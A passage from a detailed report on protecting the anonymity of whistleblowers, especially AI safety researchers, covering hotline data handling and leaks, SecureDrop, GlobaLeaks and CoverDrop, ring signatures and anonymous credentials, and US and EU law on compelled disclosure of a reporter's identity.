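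A vendor can also keep and use reports after they have served their original purpose. Two researchers analysed anonymised NAVEX hotline reports from 2004 to 2017, according to an account by one of them in Security Magazine. NAVEX's current agreement lets it keep and use client data that it has anonymised, provided nobody could use the result to identify a person. A detailed technical report would be hard to anonymise to that standard.

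### When tip-line data leaks

In March 2026 a hacker group claimed to have stolen more than 8 million submissions from P3 Global Intel, a platform that takes anonymous tips for schools and police. *Millions of Anonymous Student and Crime Tips Exposed in Major Data Breach* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that the data totaled roughly 93 gigabytes. *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App Could Have Exposed Sensitive* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reported that the group said it wanted to show that the tips were neither secure nor anonymous. P3's parent company, Navigate360, had not confirmed a breach when these reports appeared.

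P3, which handles crime tips, works in a similar way to an employer hotline. Malwarebytes' *Hackers claim to have accessed data tied to millions of crime tipsters* reported that the data the hackers claim to have accessed appeared to include personal details supplied by some tipsters, along with the unencrypted message numbers and passwords that tipsters used to follow up. Anyone with a working number and password could probably read the conversation, and might be able to reply as the tipster. A vendor can reduce this danger by storing only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets it check the password without keeping a readable copy.

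Even a leak that contained no names could expose who wrote a technical report. Before the leak, perhaps five people at the company would have read the report. Afterwards, the author's whole team could read it, and colleagues might recognize the author from a conversation that the investigators never knew about.

NAVEX's standard agreement requires it to tell the client promptly if hackers break into its systems. The agreement caps NAVEX's liability for such a breach at five times the client's annual fees, and only NAVEX and the client can claim under it. A reporter exposed by the breach would have to rely on other law for compensation, and might hear about it only if the employer posted a message in the mailbox.

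## Can a submission system avoid ever learning who the reporter is?

A vendor that receives a reporter's network address can only promise to delete it or keep it from the employer. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks, open-source submission systems that run on the Tor network, let an operator accept reports without receiving the address. But the operator then cannot tell whether an anonymous reporter works for the company. Cryptographic methods exist for proving that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member they are.

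### How SecureDrop works

News organisations use SecureDrop to receive documents from anonymous sources. The programmer Aaron Swartz developed the first version in 2012, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit, has managed it since 2013. Suppose one of the six people who knew about the dropped test run wants to tell a newspaper.

1. The source opens the newspaper's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser. The page is an onion service, a site that people can reach only through Tor, so the newspaper's server does not receive the source's network address.
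2. The server issues a random codename, which the source memorises. The server keeps only a hash of it.
3. The source types a message or uploads a file. The server receives this in readable form, then encrypts it before writing it to disk.
4. A journalist downloads the encrypted message and decrypts it. In the older set-up, the key is on a laptop that never goes online. The newer one uses a single laptop that runs each task in a separate compartment.
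5. The journalist writes a reply. The source returns later, enters the codename and reads it.

According to SecureDrop's documentation, the application records no network address or browser details, and keeps the date and time of only the latest message from each source. The security firm 7ASecurity reviewed the servers and confirmed that the source site's access log was empty (*Pentest Report*, 2024).

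The codename links all of a source's messages, like a hotline's case number. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* warns that if a source writes the codename down, anyone who finds it could read any replies still on the site, write to the journalist as the source and show that the source had visited the site.

The design's main technical weakness is that the server handles messages in readable form before encrypting them. Someone who took over the server could read codenames and messages as they arrived, along with any from the past 24 hours that were still in its memory. The intruder wouldn't have the source's network address, but might recognise the source from the facts in the report. An uploaded file could also contain the name of the account that created it. SecureDrop gives journalists a way to remove such data, but only after they have received the file.

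### Who should run it?

An AI developer could install SecureDrop for its own staff. The recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400, and setup and training may take more than a week. But the developer would be a poor host, because SecureDrop's threat model assumes that the host wants to keep its sources anonymous and will resist requests to identify them. A newspaper has good reason to do both, while a developer's executives may want to know who reported them, and they employ the people who would administer the server.

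The Freedom of the Press Foundation tells newspapers to own their servers so that anyone with a legal demand has to serve it on the newspaper, which can contest it. This arrangement is unsuitable when the source fears the organisation that owns the server. A regulator or an independent expert body would be a better host for safety reports. Organisations cannot currently share one SecureDrop installation, so a researcher who wanted to reach the board, a regulator and an outside expert body, as the Right to Warn signatories proposed, would have to use three installations, with a separate codename for each.

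Among channels for AI insiders, AIWI's Tor-based question tool comes closest to a system that never learns who the reporter is, while Anthropic and OpenAI use commercial hotlines. Researchers can also use a newspaper's SecureDrop, but that means going to the press, which carries legal risks.

### GlobaLeaks

GlobaLeaks gives each reporter a random 16-digit receipt, rather than a codename, for returning to their report. According to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*, the receipt resembles a phone number, which makes it easier for a reporter to hide. A slip of paper with 16 digits on it is less suspicious than one with a list of random words.

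Each recipient reads reports with a private key, which the system stores in encrypted form and unlocks with the recipient's password. An operator can turn on key escrow, which lets an administrator recover an account when a recipient forgets the password. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* warns that administrators who hold the escrow keys could open other users' accounts and data.

A reporter therefore needs to know both which software the operator uses and how the operator has set it up. If a developer installs GlobaLeaks with one board member as the recipient but gives escrow keys to its IT staff, those staff may be able to read reports that employees thought only the board member would see. GlobaLeaks advises operators to record their decision about escrow in their privacy policy, so an auditor could at least ask to see that record.

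### What security auditors found

Seven auditors from 7ASecurity spent 52 working days on SecureDrop in May and June 2024. They found one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, and confirmed that the project had fixed all three. None appears to have exposed a source directly. For instance, one let an attacker repeatedly log users out. They also made 15 recommendations for strengthening the system, including fully encrypting the server's disks. Without this encryption, a crash could leave readable fragments of a message on a disk that someone later steals or buys second-hand.

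Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, examined the new program that journalists use to read submissions. They found four vulnerabilities, none of high severity. The most serious affected the component that connects the program to the server. An attacker who controlled this component could replace a source's encryption key with their own, read the journalist's replies and write to the journalist in the source's name. Femmer and Sesterhenn thought taking control of it would probably be very difficult. When they checked again, the project had not fixed the flaw but planned to.

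Their comments on administrators matter more for a workplace channel. SecureDrop relies on administrators to act in good faith, and Femmer and Sesterhenn found no safeguard against one who acts in bad faith or gives in to threats. An administrator could install software that leaks messages or information about a source's identity, and the journalists would probably not have the skills to notice. The auditors recommended requiring two people for administrative work. The project promised to update its threat model, which would describe the danger more accurately but not reduce it.

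A planned redesign of SecureDrop would leave much less information on the server that could leak. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end encrypted system in which users could collect their messages without revealing to the server which ones were theirs. Sources would not have to keep any data on their devices between visits, and a message would not prove that a particular person had sent it. The paper includes mathematical proofs of the design's security. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, where several of the researchers work, planned to begin building the design into SecureDrop in 2026.

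### Hiding the fact that someone used Tor

Tor hides which site a person visits, but not that they are using Tor. 7ASecurity notes that an internet provider can detect Tor use, though not the use of SecureDrop in particular. An employer can do the same on its own network. If one of the six people on the evaluation team used Tor at the office on the afternoon a report arrived, and Tor was rare there, the company would have strong reason to suspect that person even without knowing which site they had opened.

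Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022) say in *CoverDrop* that many leading newspapers expect sources to use methods that are "either insecure or barely usable". They propose hiding sources among a newspaper's ordinary readers by building the submission channel into its app. Every reader's app would send encrypted dummy messages, known as cover traffic, and a source's real message would replace one of them. Someone watching the network should then be unable to tell a source from other readers.

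| Observer | SecureDrop or GlobaLeaks, through Tor | CoverDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Can detect Tor, but not the site | Sees the same kind of traffic from every reader |
| Operator of the channel | Does not receive a network address | Receives real and dummy messages that look alike until decrypted |
| Employer monitoring a work device | May record the screen or keystrokes | May record the screen or keystrokes |
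| Manager who reads the report | May recognise the author from the facts | May recognise the author from the facts |

CoverDrop therefore offers better protection only against people who watch the network. That could still matter a great deal to a researcher whose employer works closely with a government that can monitor internet traffic. CoverDrop also doesn't require the reporter to install Tor Browser, which might look odd if someone later examines the phone.

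### Proving membership with a ring signature

A newspaper can accept a document from a stranger because its journalists check the story before publishing it. A board member deciding whether to delay a launch may want some evidence straight away that the author of a safety report works at the company. A staff card would provide that evidence but would also identify the author.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced one solution, the ring signature. In an ordinary digital signature, a person signs a text with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A ring signature uses several people's public keys. It proves that someone with one of the matching private keys signed the text, without showing which key they used.

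Suppose each of the six people on the evaluation team has a public key, which defines a calculation that turns an answer into a number. Anyone can do the calculation, but only the holder of the matching private key can reverse it to find an answer that gives a particular number. A valid signature consists of six answers, one for each person, whose numbers add up to a target that depends on the exact text of the report. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all the numbers are below 100 and any hundreds in the total are dropped.

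The text of this report gives a target of 37. The author picks a random answer for each of the five colleagues and calculates the number each one produces, getting 12, 85, 40, 63 and 9. These add up to 209, which leaves 9 after dropping the hundreds. The author's own number must therefore be 28, and the author uses their private key to work backwards to an answer that produces it.

A board member can do all six calculations forwards and confirm that the total is 37. The author worked out one answer backwards, but it looks as random as the other five. Even a company that collected all six private keys could not tell from the signature who made it. The real method uses numbers so large that nobody can find the last answer by trial and error, and it combines them in a way that is harder to cheat than addition.

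The five colleagues don't have to agree or even know about it, because the author needs only their public keys. Software teams often have such keys already. Femmer and Sesterhenn, for example, counted 43 keys used to sign changes to SecureDrop's code and documentation. But the author's private key may be on a work laptop, where the employer's monitoring software could record its use.

### What the signature does not prove

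If the six keys are genuine and nobody has stolen one, the board member knows that one of these six people signed this text. The signature doesn't show that the report is true, or that the signer wrote it. It also doesn't remove clues in the text, so the person who objected at the review meeting would still attract 58% of the suspicion among the six.

Signing can even make the author easier to identify. Suppose that, before seeing the signature, the company thought there was a 20% chance that the author was someone outside the team who had heard the story from a friend. The chance that the objector was the author would then be only about 47%. The signature proves that the author is one of the six, which rules out the outsider and raises the objector's chance to 58%.

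The author could instead sign with the keys of all 40 people who can see the model's evaluation results. The board member would still know the report came from someone with access. The company might guess from the contents that the author was one of the six, but the signature would no longer confirm it. The larger group is therefore usually better for an author who needs to prove only that they are an insider, as long as its members could plausibly have written the report.

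### Anonymous staff credentials

Few companies have public keys for everyone on their staff. A company, or an outside body working with it, could instead issue each employee a digital credential. The employee would later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information that proves it.

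A reporter might also be able to use an existing company email account. Many mail servers attach a digital signature to each message they send. In principle, an employee could prove that they hold a message signed by the company and sent from a staff address, without revealing the address. The author could then be anyone with a company email account, perhaps any of the 3,000 people at the invented developer. A former employee who had kept an old message might also be able to produce the proof. Copying the message to a personal device could leave a record in the employer's logs.

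The timing of credentials can matter as much as their design. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unseen at the Gate, Opened Only in Council* that if employees request a credential only when they are about to report, the issuer can match its records with the reports that arrive soon afterwards. If only two people requested credentials in the week of the report about the dropped run, the company would have two suspects, even if the mathematics behind the credentials was sound.

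In the AWARE system, an issuer gives every registered user a "pre-token" on a fixed schedule. A user can later prove that they own one when filing a report, without contacting the issuer again, and even the issuer cannot link the proof to a particular person. In the developers' tests, a user's computer prepared a report of about one megabyte in roughly 12 milliseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle.

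AWARE also prevents any one recipient from reading a report alone, because a set number of committee members must decrypt it together. If a report needs three members of a committee of five, one corrupt member cannot open it and pass it to the chief executive. But three members who refuse to help can prevent it from ever being opened. Sending a readable copy to all five, which is closer to what William Saunders proposed, avoids this problem but lets any one of them leak the report.

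A credential system can also include a way to identify its users. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around the EU's whistleblower directive, which requires employers to accept reports from certain people and follow them up by set deadlines. The system separates enrolment from reporting, divides trust among several organisations, gives reporters pseudonyms and allows "controlled identity disclosure". Such disclosure may suit a confidential channel that has to handle a serious dispute, but an employee who wants no one to be able to recover their name needs a system without it. If a credential system uses pseudonyms, that employee also needs to find out whether anyone can reverse them.

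### When every sender is known

These methods hide the author's identity only in the proof of membership. If an author posts a ring-signed report from their own account on the company's chat system, the account identifies them. The author still needs Tor or some other way to hide where the report came from.

In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels*, Agrikola, Couteau and Maier (2022) asked whether cryptography could remove this need. In their model, everyone can see who sent each message, and there is no trusted party or anonymous network. One participant secretly sends a report while the others post random-looking data, and at the end anyone can reconstruct the report from the whole conversation. They called this "anonymous transfer" and asked whether the sender could stay hidden.

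They proved that no such method can both deliver the report almost every time and keep an attacker's chance of identifying the sender negligibly better than guessing. They also sketched a method with weaker protection, in which the attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks as the conversation gets longer. It works only if the attacker's computing time exceeds the participants' by no more than a fixed amount, and it relies on an idealised way of scrambling programs that nobody knows how to build.

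Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2023) answered most of the questions that remained open in *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing*. They proved that no method in this model gives meaningful anonymity against attackers who can use any amount of computing time that cryptographers treat as feasible. Even against attackers with only about as much computing time as the participants, no method can do substantially better than the weak protection that Agrikola and colleagues sketched.

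An attacker with enough computing time can cut the conversation off after each message, complete it many times with random data, and measure how often the report appears. The report almost never appears when the cut is at the start, and almost always appears when it is at the end. The other participants' random messages are as likely to lower this rate as to raise it, so the sender's messages must account for the increase. The attacker can therefore look for the person whose messages tend to raise the rate. A longer conversation spreads the increase over more messages, which makes each one less revealing but does not remove the pattern.

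These theorems don't apply to SecureDrop, because Tor hides who sent each message. But they show that an employer could not make a chat system with named users strongly anonymous by adding encryption. A designer has to rely on something outside the conversation, such as the assumption that no one is watching both ends of a Tor connection.

### What an outsider can check

Experts outside the Freedom of the Press Foundation can read SecureDrop's code and check the proofs behind its planned protocol, but it is harder to confirm that an organisation runs the code they read. One safeguard is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published code and confirm that the result is identical to the program being distributed. 7ASecurity's assessment found that SecureDrop did not meet this standard, because its developers built the software on their own laptops. Malware on a developer's laptop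 could therefore add something to the program that nobody would find in the public code. 7ASecurity recommended building the software on a controlled service that would produce signed records of how it made each version.

Even a perfect copy of the program would not prove that the server running it can be trusted. 7ASecurity tested demonstration sites and a set-up resembling a real one, so its findings apply to the software and not to any particular newspaper's server. Even if an auditor inspected a real server, its administrator could change it afterwards. In 2017 the Freedom of the Press Foundation warned news organisations about a flaw that could have let an attacker read messages in a server's memory. According to The Intercept's *Why we reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017), the foundation thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had used the flaw, but advised organisations that might face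 a hostile government to reinstall the system anyway. Reinstalling was presumably easier than proving that nobody had tampered with the old server.

Tor reduces how much a reporter has to trust the server. SecureDrop's source site is available only through Tor, so a dishonest administrator who turned on every log would still not receive the reporter's network address, unless they also attacked Tor or the reporter's browser. A reporter can confirm that the site's address is an onion address before typing anything. Relying on Tor is much safer than relying on a vendor's statement that it deletes connection logs.

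End-to-end encryption would give similar protection to the text of the report, but it depends on the program that encrypts it. If the server sends that program each time someone opens the page, a dishonest administrator could send an altered version to one visitor and the genuine one to everybody else, including the auditor. Reporters would need a way to check that they had all received the same program.

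The reporter's device is the hardest part of the system for anyone else to check. SecureDrop's threat model assumes that the reporter has an authentic copy of Tor Browser, is on the genuine site and is using a computer free of malicious software. An employer's monitoring program on a work laptop would violate the last assumption, and neither the newspaper nor an auditor of its server could detect it.

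## When can a court or authority force disclosure of a reporter's identity?

A newspaper that runs SecureDrop can truthfully tell a judge that it never had a source's network address. Hotline vendors, websites and employers usually hold more identifying information, and there are four main legal ways to force them to disclose it.

| Route | Who may use it | Main test | Must anyone tell the reporter? |
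|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena (a legal demand for records or testimony) to identify an unknown author | Someone suing that author | In many US states, evidence for every part of the claim | The claimant must usually try |
| Discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit | Either side | Whether the name is relevant, and whether the need for it outweighs the harm | Not automatically |
| Criminal or grand-jury demand | Prosecutors | In the federal courts covering California, that the investigation is in good faith | Generally not |
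| Data access request | A person accused in the report, mainly in Europe | No reason needed, but the company must protect other people's rights | No |

### Suing an unknown author

A US company that objects to an anonymous posting can sue "John Doe" and ask the court to let it subpoena the website for the name. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts want to see some evidence first. The best-known test comes from the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2001), in *Dendrite v. Doe*. Dendrite, which supplied products and services to drug companies, wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had accused it on a message board of changing its accounting to boost earnings. The court set out four steps:

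1. The claimant tries to notify the author, including by posting on the same message board, and the author gets time to object.
2. The claimant sets out the exact words it is suing over.
3. The claimant produces evidence for every element of its claim.
4. The judge weighs the author's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had not shown that the comments harmed it.

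Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a shorter test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a suit over comments on a blog. The trial judge had ordered disclosure under a standard that required little more than good faith from the claimant. The Supreme Court reversed the order because it found that this standard protected anonymous speakers too little. Its own test kept the notice and evidence steps and dropped the other two. California requires the first three steps but leaves out the final weighing, according to a case summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. In the case it summarises, ZL Technologies wanted to know who had criticised it on the review site Glassdoor. The trial judge refused, likening the reviews to writing on "bathroom walls", but the California Court of Appeal decided that ZL had enough evidence to proceed.

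Safety researchers are more exposed than most online critics because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Truth defeats a defamation claim but not a claim that someone revealed a secret. An accurate account of an unpublished test may be better evidence of a breach than a vague one. In *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Jean Doe*, the court that decided *Dendrite* allowed a company to pursue the name of a suspected employee who had allegedly posted confidential information. Machine Zone, the games company in Wang's experiment, made a similar claim in California and lost because it had not produced enough evidence that the review disclosed anything confidential, according to Justia's summary of *Glassdoor, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017).

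These tests do little to protect someone who reports internally, because they apply when a court is deciding whether to order disclosure. An employer doesn't need a court order to search its own records, and it may not need one for the hotline vendor's records either if their contract gives it ownership of the data. Glassdoor fought Machine Zone in court on its user's behalf, but a hotline vendor that did the same would be opposing its own client.

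An employer would struggle to find grounds to sue an employee who reports through the company's own hotline, because the report doesn't disclose secrets to anyone outside the company. A manager named in the report might sue for defamation, but US law often protects honest reports to people who need to know. An employee who sends the same report to a newspaper or an outside expert faces a much greater risk of a lawsuit.

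A reporter's protection can also depend on how they sent the message. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, Judge Fisher (2013) relaxed the *Dendrite* test for people who had allegedly broken into a hospital's email system to send its staff insulting messages about managers. He compared this to breaking into the building and spray-painting the walls. By the same logic, an employee who borrows a colleague's account to send a warning could lose protection they would have kept by using an authorised channel.

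### Lawsuits already under way

In US discovery, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and subpoena third parties. Judges can limit these demands, and in 1993 one judge strictly limited them for a group of anonymous whistleblowers.

Charles Hamel, a former oil broker, had passed on reports of environmental wrongdoing at Alyeska, which operates the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. When he later sued the company over an undercover operation against him, Alyeska demanded documents that would identify his sources. One judge ordered Hamel to hand them over, but Judge Sporkin (1993) reconsidered the demand in *Management Information Technologies, Inc. v. Alyeska Pipeline Service Co.* and refused it. Alyeska had offered to let only its lawyers see the names, but Sporkin would not order disclosure until he was satisfied that the sources would be safe from retaliation. He found an assurance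 that federal law would protect them insufficient, citing research showing that employers often retaliate through poor appraisals and worse assignments, which are hard to challenge.

Sporkin also considered the names "at best marginally relevant". Whether Alyeska could justify its operation depended on what it knew when the operation began, and the sources could add little to that. He thought it would be "a tragic irony" if the company got from a court what it had allegedly tried to get by unlawful means.

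The ruling is encouraging for reporters, but other judges need not follow a single trial judge's decision. Sporkin also said he would reconsider if the names became clearly relevant at trial. In the invented example of the dropped test run, suppose the developer fires the manager responsible, and the manager sues, claiming the report was false. The report's author would then be an important witness, and a judge would have much more reason to order disclosure.

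The informer's privilege gives firmer protection to someone who reports to a government agency. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that an employer must show substantial need before the government has to identify its informants during discovery. In *Quality Stamping Products Company*, a case before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an employer asked at a hearing who had complained about it, alleging that the complaint was meant as harassment. The Labor Department refused to answer, and the judge upheld the refusal. A private hotline vendor cannot rely on this privilege.

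Lawyers who promise to protect a source face the same difficulty as the vendor. The New York City Bar Association (2023) reported that in many securities cases, witnesses talked only after lawyers promised to do all they could to hide their identities, and opposing lawyers then demanded the names in discovery.

A reporter who sues over retaliation usually gives up anonymity towards the employer, and the court may also let other parties see the paperwork. The U.S. Department of Labor's digest of rulings, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, includes a 2010 decision that neither the Act, which covers fraud at public companies, nor the department's guidelines prevented disclosure of a whistleblower complaint in a lawsuit.

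If a developer sues a former researcher for taking trade secrets, its lawyers can ask for the researcher's messages to journalists and outside experts. They can also question the researcher under oath about whether they wrote a particular report. Federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but it does not give them a right to stay anonymous. The protection may not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

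### Criminal investigations

Prosecutors can obtain a reporter's identity more easily than civil claimants can. *In re Grand Jury Subpoena, No. 16-03-217* (Judge Tallman, 2017) arose from a federal grand jury's investigation of a contractor that administered healthcare programmes for veterans. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence and decides whether to bring charges. Employees had posted 125 reviews of the contractor on Glassdoor. Prosecutors first demanded data about everyone who had posted one, then settled for data about the people who wrote eight critical reviews. The data included network addresses, posting times, email addresses, CVs and payment details.

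Glassdoor refused and accepted a finding of contempt, with a penalty of $5,000 a day that the trial court suspended during the appeal. Glassdoor lost the appeal. The judges applied a test from *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 Supreme Court ruling about journalists' sources, that requires a witness to cooperate unless the investigation is in bad faith. The EFF, a digital rights group, called this a very weak standard and said bad faith is hard to prove.

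Glassdoor had warned its users that it would obey subpoenas, which further weakened its case. A firmer promise might not have helped, because some of the journalists in *Branzburg* had promised their sources secrecy and still lost.

The prosecutors wanted the eight reviewers as possible witnesses and did not accuse them of anything. Some safety reporters would be glad to hear from a prosecutor, but a witness who testifies at a trial will normally become known to the defendant, which may be the witness's employer. Reporters may also get no warning. Under the Stored Communications Act, which covers many online services, federal prosecutors can obtain basic account records without telling the account holder, and a court can order the service not to tell them either.

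### What US whistleblower laws keep secret

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 contains one of the clearer US confidentiality rules. It bars the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower" (quoted in Marcum and Young). The rule therefore covers identifying details as well as names.

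The SEC must keep information that could identify a whistleblower confidential, with three main exceptions. It may have to give the information to a defendant in a public case. It may share the information with the Justice Department and certain other authorities, which must normally keep it confidential too. The Attorney General may also present it to a grand jury, or share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation.

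The rule binds the SEC and the authorities it shares information with, so it does not stop an employer or a hotline vendor from revealing a name. It also covers only tips about possible breaches of securities law. A researcher could use it to report that a developer had misled investors about a safety test, but probably not to report that the test was too weak. People can file anonymously through a lawyer, though they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them a reward.

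California's SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports and forbids retaliation, but it has no general rule against disclosing a reporter's identity. Its confidentiality provisions concern what the state publishes. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not require an anonymous channel. Bullock and Arnold note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the Act would only require companies to refrain from retaliating.

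Marcum and Young compared nine federal laws and found that none adequately defined either anonymity or confidentiality. Two of them promised whistleblowers anonymity anyway.

### European confidentiality and its exception

Article 16 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive prohibits employers and regulators from disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the authorised staff who handle reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The ban also covers information from which someone could deduce the identity "directly or indirectly", a phrase that also appears in the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy. EU countries must have penalties for violations.

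The exception covers investigations by national authorities and court proceedings. EU or national law must require the disclosure, which must also be necessary and proportionate. Protecting the accused person's defence rights can be a sufficient reason. The authority must first warn the reporter and give its reasons in writing, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or court case. An authority could therefore cite the need for secrecy to skip the warning in the kind of case where a reporter would most want a lawyer.

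Article 16 does not clearly prohibit guessing who wrote a report. If a manager reads a properly handled report and recognises the author from its contents, nobody has disclosed a name. But a company that gave the manager an unredacted copy could still have broken the rule, because it supplied the identifying details.

Article 6 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets each country decide whether employers and authorities must accept anonymous reports. It also protects anonymous reporters against retaliation if they are later identified, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported and used a route the Directive allows.

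### When the accused asks to see the file

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data without giving a reason. The company normally has a month to reply. If the manager responsible for the dropped run worked in Dublin, they could ask for every document about themselves, including the anonymous report. The GDPR also entitles people to any available information about where their data came from, which could be read to include the reporter's name.

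The GDPR limits this right where a copy would harm other people's rights and freedoms. Article 16 of the Directive should also prevent disclosure, since an access request is neither an official investigation nor a court case. The Directive's introduction asks countries to restrict data protection rights where necessary to stop attempts to identify reporters. National laws differ on this, so the result may depend on the country.

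The company would still have to decide what to release. An anonymous report has no name to remove, but if the words "our review meeting" were left in, the manager would learn that the author was one of four people. A short summary of the accusation would be safer, but it might not give the accused person enough detail to respond, and the Directive also protects that person's right to be heard and to see their file.

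The GDPR does not require the company to tell the reporter about the request. A cautious company could post a message in the reporter's anonymous mailbox and ask which details would be dangerous to release.

California's privacy law gives employees a similar right of access, but companies only have to disclose the categories of sources they collected the information from, so the right is a less direct way to identify a reporter.

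### Records that do not exist

These legal protections work only if the people who hold identifying records comply with them. Marcum and Young describe how Thomas Drake and colleagues at the US National Security Agency complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002, expecting confidentiality. When the FBI later looked for the source of press stories about surveillance, a lawyer in the inspector general's office allegedly wanted to tell the FBI about the complainants, despite his duty to protect them. In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of Drake, three colleagues and a former congressional staff member.

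Nobody can hand over a record they never made. If the prosecutors in the Glassdoor case had served the same demand on a newspaper using SecureDrop, the newspaper could have given them little beyond the messages, though the messages might have been enough to identify someone.

The operator has to set its data retention policy before any demand arrives. Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to preserve relevant records, and deleting them can lead to penalties. A vendor that routinely deletes connection data within hours is in a much better position than one that starts deleting it after a subpoena.

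A court can also order someone to start keeping records. US prosecutors can obtain an order to log the network addresses of future connections if they certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. A reporter who returned to a hotline's mailbox from home could then reveal an address that nobody had recorded on the first visit. If the reporter connected through Tor, the log would contain only the address of a Tor relay.

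The reporter's own testimony is harder to protect. If only four people could have written the report, a party to a lawsuit may be able to question all four under oath. The author would have to admit writing it, lie and risk prosecution for perjury, or find a legal ground for refusing to answer. Tallman explains that under *Branzburg*, people have no constitutional right to refuse a grand jury's questions about what they wrote anonymously, except to avoid incriminating themselves.

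### Proving that the employer knew

Staying anonymous makes it harder for a reporter to prove retaliation in a later lawsuit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's complaint rules, for example, an employee has to show that the employer "knew or suspected" that they made the report. Under SB 53, the employee must provide evidence that their protected activity contributed to the punishment. If they do, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

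A reporter can more easily prove that the employer suspected them of writing the report than that it knew they had, but the employer usually holds the evidence. A message in which a manager speculated about the author would help, as would a record that someone searched the access logs soon after the report arrived. Marcum and Young point out that a company could identify a reporter from its logs and let the system overwrite them before the reporter sued. Short retention periods can therefore protect a reporter from being identified but also erase evidence the reporter later needs. This is another reason to keep records of investigators' searches longer than records of who visited the hotline.

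Under the Directive, if a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its actions. The employer could still respond that it didn't know who wrote the report, and a well-designed anonymous channel would make that believable.

An anonymous reporter also has to prove that they wrote the report. The case number and password for the mailbox would be good evidence, so a reporter who destroys them for safety may lose an easy way to prove it. Keeping them with a lawyer would reduce the risk that someone finds them at the reporter's home. The case number and password would still not prove that the employer knew who wrote the report.

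## Can a lawyer or other intermediary separate a concern from its author?

A lawyer can look after an anonymous reporter's mailbox password, and can also deliver the report, so that the company or regulator deals only with the lawyer.

One trusted person, the intermediary, learns the author's name, confirms where they work, and looks at their evidence. The intermediary then rewrites the concern, sends it on, and relays questions and answers. In the invented example of the dropped test run, the intermediary could check the author's staff card and notes, tell the board that the source is a current employee, and leave out the words "our review meeting". If the board asked who else was in the room, the intermediary could decline to answer.

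A ring signature can also prove that an author belongs to a group, but unlike an intermediary, it cannot judge the author's evidence or recognise a question that is dangerous to answer. To get that judgement, the author has to trust one person with their name. The report is then anonymous to everyone except the intermediary, who keeps the name confidential.

### Filing an anonymous tip with the SEC

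The SEC has turned this arrangement into a formal procedure. Under Rule 21F-7, as FindLaw reproduces it, anonymous reporters must have a lawyer, whose name and contact details go to the SEC in place of their own. Rule 21F-9, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), sets out the steps:

1. The reporter completes the SEC's tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer.
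2. The lawyer verifies the reporter's identity, reviews the form and certifies that, as far as they know, it is true and complete.
3. The reporter consents in advance to the SEC seeing the signed form if it becomes concerned that they knowingly lied or used false documents.
4. The lawyer submits the information and accepts a legal duty to hand over the signed form within seven days if the SEC asks for it on those grounds.

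If the SEC then wins more than $1 million in penalties, the reporter can claim a reward, but must first give the SEC their name. The SEC's *Online TCR and Form TCR Supporting Statement* (2025) describes the signed-form process as being for anonymous reporters who want a reward, so someone who doesn't want money may be able to send a tip without a lawyer.

The signed form addresses a common objection to anonymous reports, that their authors can lie without consequences. An AI developer's board could ask for a similar form. But the SEC needs only "concerns" about a false statement to demand the form, and the rule doesn't require a judge to agree. A board with the same power could identify an author because it disliked the report, so a neutral outsider would need to decide whether the evidence of lying was strong enough.

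The lawyer has to verify who the reporter is, but the rule does not specifically require proof of where they work, a gap that would matter for safety reports.

Attachments are risky even with a lawyer involved. *SEC Whistleblower Program*, a guide by the whistleblower law firm Zuckerman Law, advises clients and their lawyers to consider whether a document's value as evidence outweighs the risk of exposing its source. If the developer had marked each copy of the test results differently, the lawyer might not be able to see the mark.

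### Can a court make the lawyer give the name?

Attorney-client privilege generally protects what a client and lawyer tell each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. It usually doesn't protect the client's name, because the fact that someone has hired a lawyer is seldom part of the advice.

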